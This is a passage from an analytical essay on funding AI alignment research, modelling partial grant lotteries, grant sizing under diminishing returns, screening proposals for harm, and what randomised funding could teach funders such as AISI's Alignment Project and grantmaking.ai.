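In this model, a lottery across the whole pool gives up more value when payoffs are heavy-tailed, because even a score that shifts the odds only slightly is worth using when the prize is very large. People often draw the opposite conclusion from heavy tails, since nobody can foresee the great successes. The case for a wide lottery depends on *r* being close to zero, or on scores being worse at recognising exceptional projects than at ranking ordinary ones. The NIH records, which cover only funded work, gave no sign that scores have this second weakness, but venture firms that let one partner approve a deal evidently worry about it.

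### Finding projects far above the bar

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post of advice to a new grantmaker, argues that sorting proposals near the funding line matters little. Suppose a grantmaker finds a $1 million project ten times as good as the least valuable project the funder would support. If it replaces a project at that bar, the gain is worth $9 million. That is 18 times the $500,000 gained by rescuing a $1 million project 1.5 times as good as the bar, or by stopping one half as good as the bar. The post therefore recommends working out which projects ought to exist and then getting people to start them. Hazell likewise describes headhunting founders as part of a grantmaker's job.

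The arithmetic is right, but the grantmaker has to know that the project is ten times as good. If the bar is the pool's average, σ = 2 and *r* = 0.3, a project would need a score 4.1 standard deviations above average before a funder should expect it to be worth ten times the mean. Fewer than one project in 50,000 would score that high. If *r* were 0.7, about one in 100 would. A grantmaker who regularly finds "ten times" projects therefore either knows much more about them than a reviewer learns from a proposal, or is overestimating them. Someone who has worked with a founder for years might know that much more. Searching could also bring in better projects than an open call does, which would help even a funder with poor judgment.

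### How large each grant should be

Once a funder has estimated the value of its projects, it still has to decide how much to give each. Suppose a project with promise *v* and a grant of *m* dollars produces value *v* × *m*ᵇ, where *b* is between 0 and 1. Returns diminish quickly when *b* is small and slowly when it is near 1. In the best split, the last dollar given to each project achieves the same amount. That last dollar is worth *b* × *v* × *m*^(*b* − 1), and setting this equal across projects gives

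best grant ∝ *v*^(1/(1 − *b*))

A project twice as promising as another should get 4 times as much money if *b* is 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the most promising project should get everything.

This makes large grants very sensitive to exaggerated estimates. In the earlier example of ten organisations, the best-looking one appeared to achieve 2.03 times as much as the average but really achieved 1.21 times as much. If the other nine are average, its share of the budget should be:

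| *b* | Share if the funder believes 2.03 | Share after correcting to 1.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 14% |
| 0.76 | 68% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 43% |

The middle row uses Fortin and Currie's estimate for citations in animal biology. With any of these values, a funder that doesn't adjust its first estimate gives the favourite more than twice what it should.

The formula also shows what a funder must believe to justify a large grant. Resolution's grant is about 16% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Suppose Coefficient divided the rest equally among 50 other grantees. If *b* were 0.5, Resolution would have to be 3.1 times as promising as each of them for its grant to be the right size. The required ratio would fall to 1.7 if *b* were 0.76, and to 1.25 if *b* were 0.9. Two people who agree about the quality of Resolution's research could therefore still disagree about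 the grant if they expect returns to diminish at different rates.

Nobody has measured *b* for alignment, so a funder should avoid a split that does badly if its guess is wrong. Take $10 million and two projects, one known to be twice as promising as the other:

| Split between the better and the weaker project | Value lost if *b* = 0.5 | Value lost if *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million and $5 million | 5% | 20% |
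| $8 million and $2 million | none | 6% |
| $10 million and nothing | 11% | almost none |

The uneven split never loses more than 6%. A funder that also doubts its estimate of promise should move closer to equal shares, because equal grants keep it from giving too much to the wrong project.

### What the model leaves out

The model adds up expected values, so it leaves out the risk that projects sharing an assumption will fail together. It also leaves out fixed costs. The formula for grant size gives every project something, because the first pound given to a project always achieves the most. With *b* at 0.5, a project a quarter as promising as another gets a sixteenth as much money. If the better one gets £1 million, the weaker one gets £62,500, which may not pay for the computing power for a single useful experiment. A funder should raise such a grant to the smallest useful amount or drop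 it.

Learning can make an uncertain project worth more than its expected value. Suppose one project is certain to be worth 1, and another has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. Both have the same expected value. If a cheap first grant reveals what the uncertain project is worth, the funder can put its main budget there when the news is good and into the safe project otherwise. The expected value of the main budget rises to

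0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Deadlines make it less valuable to wait for a trial's results, so a trial's length can matter as much as its findings. If there is a one in three chance each year that it becomes too late for the research to matter, waiting one year reduces the 1.9 to about 1.3, which is still better than committing everything now. Waiting two years reduces it to 0.84, so the funder would do better to commit everything immediately.

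Finally, the model assumes a fixed budget, although much of the expected new money depends on the share prices of AI companies. Chen suspects that even established donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to those prices. TNW warns that if they fall, funding for independent scrutiny of AI will shrink just as the case for scrutiny grows stronger. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because extra funding would also be worth much less if AI progress had stalled. These may be different crashes, since investors could lose faith in AI companies while powerful models remain in use and still need watching. A funder that plans to pay in instalments can protect itself by keeping the money for later instalments in assets that don't rise and fall with AI shares.

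### A partial lottery for alignment grants

Since a draw is cheap near the funding line and expensive elsewhere, an alignment funder could run one like this:

1. Reviewers check every proposal for possible harm and basic competence.
2. They score the remaining proposals separately, before any discussion.
3. The funder accepts the clear favourites and rejects the clearly weak proposals.
4. It reserves a fixed number of places for a draw among those in between.
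5. It follows both the winners and the losers of the draw.

The Swiss rule would put most of an alignment shortlist into the draw because reviewers agree so little. Fixing the number of places in advance avoids this.

The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. AISI had expert reviewers assess the full proposals in depth, then convened a moderation board. It could then have funded the top 40, rejected the bottom 20 and chosen the other 20 grants by lottery from the 41 in the middle. At grantmaking.ai, which funded 33 of 91 endorsed projects, reviewers could have picked 22 and chosen the other 11 by lottery from the next 22.

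The table shows the expected value lost compared with funding strictly by score, assuming equal grants and σ = 2 for each shortlist and each pool of applications.

| Round | Design | Loss if *r* = 0.1 | Loss if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Draw 20 of the 60 grants from the middle | 1.5% | 3% |
| Alignment Project | Draw all 60 from the shortlist | 11% | 26% |
| Alignment Project | Draw all 60 from 800 applications | 30% | 63% |
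| grantmaking.ai | Draw 11 of the 33 grants from the middle | 1% | 2% |
| grantmaking.ai | Draw all 33 from the endorsed projects | 18% | 39% |
| grantmaking.ai | Draw all 33 from 581 applications | 32% | 65% |

For the Alignment Project's £27 million, the small draw would cost the equivalent of £400,000 to £800,000, or one or two average grants. For grantmaking.ai's $1 million, it would cost $9,000 to $20,000, which is less than one grant. The true costs are probably lower, because screening has already made the shortlisted projects more alike.

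Drawing lots among all the endorsed projects would save reviewers from ranking them. If three reviewers at grantmaking.ai each spent half an hour on each of the 91 projects, ranking would take 137 hours. Even if *r* were only 0.1, ranking would add the equivalent of $176,000 to the value of the round, or about $1,300 per hour of review. Staff across the field handle about $6,500 in grants an hour, so they would have to improve those grants by a fifth to gain as much from an hour spent elsewhere. Ranking a shortlist therefore looks worthwhile even when scores are weak predictors, unless it takes much longer than this.

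Reviewers also need a way to decide which proposals belong in the middle. The S-process software lets funders simulate many ways of dividing authority among the recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A funder could run such simulations and enter into the lottery the projects that win money under some reasonable divisions but not others. The simulations would show everyone that funding for those projects depended on whose judgment the funder trusted.

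A lottery can unbalance a portfolio by chance. If four of the 41 proposals in the Alignment Project's draw came from a neglected field, there would be a 6% chance that none of them won. AISI could avoid this by choosing two of the four in a separate draw. Its grants also ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a single draw might spend the whole budget on a few expensive projects. If staff then skipped any proposal that no longer fitted the budget, they would favour cheap ones. Separate draws for small and large grants would solve both problems.

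### What winners and losers could teach

A lottery gives a funder two groups that differ only by luck, so any later difference between them can be attributed to the funding. But 20 winners and 21 losers are too few to detect a difference in research quality unless it is at least about one standard deviation. With σ = 2, typical winners would have to achieve nearly eight times as much as typical losers for the difference to be detectable.

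AISI could also use the same groups to answer the simpler question of whether its grants bring people into the field or pay for work they would do anyway. If 90% of the winners were still working on alignment two years later, compared with 45% of the losers, AISI would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

grantmaking.ai could collect cases faster. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform aims to give away about $1 million a month if its first round goes well. With 11 drawn grants a month, it would have 132 winners and 132 losers after a year, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Bendiscioli and colleagues also urge funders to run such studies together, which would help those with only one round a year.

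A funder can test its reviewers by comparing the projects it drew by lottery with the favourites it funded outright, since both groups get money. At grantmaking.ai, there would be 22 favourites and 11 drawn projects each month. If *r* is 0.3, the difference should become clear after about 18 months of grants. If *r* is 0.1, that would take about 14 years. A funder that found no difference after two or three years could conclude that its reviewers were probably not very good, but not that they were useless.

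Measuring success is the hard part. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward to sabotage it unexpectedly passed, so the city still got a new voting method. The update doesn't settle whether the grant was a success. An alignment funder should decide before the draw what will count as success, and later have the results judged by people who don't know which applicants won.

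The funder also has to keep in touch with losing applicants. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* says that recipients must post public updates every quarter and that applicants must report other funding they receive during the round. Losers have no duty to post updates, so a funder should ask all applicants to agree to a short follow-up when they apply, and perhaps pay them for it. It should also keep asking about other funding, because if another donor finds a losing project on the platform and funds it, comparing winners with losers will understate what a grant achieves.

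A funder could also test its quick first screening. AISI might pick 30 of its roughly 700 rejected applications at random and send them to the full assessment without telling the panel which they were. If the panel approved several, AISI would know that the first stage was losing good projects. If the panel rejected all 30, as many as one in ten of the 700 might still be worth funding, or about 70 projects, which is more than the programme funded. The check would take 30 applicants several weeks each, so AISI should fund any project that passes.

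### Projects that could do harm

The model also omits the harm that alignment grants can do, since its worst outcome is a project that achieves nothing. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the extra revenue may pay for a more capable successor. People can learn from stress tests how to produce the behaviour that researchers meant to study.

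ARM Fund, which funds AI safety work, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it tries to screen out projects with too high a risk of harm. It also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or make others afraid to ask questions.

Suppose 5% of the proposals in a pool are harmful, and each does ten times as much harm as a safe project does good. A random draw without screening would achieve, per grant,

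0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

More than half the value is gone. Now suppose three reviewers check each proposal independently, and each notices 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones.

| Rule | Harmful projects stopped | Safe projects stopped | Value per grant in a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Two objections needed | 65% | 0.7% | 0.80 |
| One objection is enough | 94% | 14% | 0.96 |

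A funder with plenty of applicants can accept losing 14% of the safe ones. But if reviewers tend to object to unfamiliar ideas, some of the most valuable projects will be among those lost. The funder can limit this loss by having someone with relevant expertise look more closely at any project that draws a single objection. The figures also depend on reviewers making different mistakes.

This screening has to come before the draw because a lottery gives a harmful proposal the same odds as a safe one. Checking only the winners afterward would be less work, but staff might hesitate to take a grant away from someone who had just won it. The losers would also include unchecked projects, so comparing them with the winners would no longer show the effect of the funding.

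For the same reason, a draw is a poor way to choose among proposals that nobody has time to understand. Reviewers who can't tell whether a project is good also can't tell whether it is safe. A study that asks people to annotate old papers could enter the draw after a brief check, but a proposal to make AI agents better at long tasks should wait until an expert has reviewed it, however promising it looks.

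Publishing applications lets more people spot a danger. The early plan for grantmaking.ai was to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, but applicants in the actual round could keep certain sensitive details private, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. That is sensible, since a public description of a dangerous method can do harm even if nobody funds it. Someone still needs to review the private details, because they may be what makes a project unsafe.

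### Whether money with little scrutiny helps or hurts

Alignment researchers disagree about what would happen if a government or a new donor put very large sums into the field without understanding it. Some would rather the money not come, because they expect it to attract so many people doing alignment in name only that they would outnumber everyone else. Newcomers would then learn from weak research, and good researchers would have trouble finding one another. Cancer research can tolerate a lot of wasted work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. Alignment research has no equivalent test, so poor work could set the standard for what counts as success.

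This would also damage the screening that a partial lottery relies on. Suppose a funder recruits three reviewers at random from the field. If half the field can judge proposals well, half of all panels will have a competent majority. If only a tenth of the field can, fewer than 3% of panels will. Careless grants in one year could make the next year's choices worse.

Other researchers reply that grantmakers already rely on superficial signs of quality, so spreading money more evenly would do little extra harm. On this view, the surest way to get more good research is to pay more people to do it for longer. Machine learning, for example, is a huge field with a lot of public money, and it makes rapid progress. France has many secure, publicly funded posts in mathematics and is exceptionally strong in the subject.

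These examples come from fields with better feedback than alignment research. Mathematicians can check a proof and machine-learning researchers can run a benchmark, but an alignment theorist's proof can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. The optimists' argument is therefore stronger for experiments with measurable results than for theory about future AI. The pessimists exaggerate the difference between public and private money. The Alignment Project, a government programme, rejected more than nine in ten applicants after two rounds of expert review.

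Careless grants could also speed up dangerous AI, which some of the pessimists consider the more serious worry. Even if most of these grants achieved nothing, a few that made AI systems more capable could outweigh the good ones. In the example above, if one project in eleven were harmful, an unscreened draw would do as much harm as good on average, and with any larger share, extra money would do net harm.

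A lottery for 20 places among proposals that experts have already checked carries little of this risk. A funder that wanted to spend $1 billion by lottery would have to lower its pass mark a long way to find enough applicants, and the quality and safety of the pool would depend on how far it lowered the mark.
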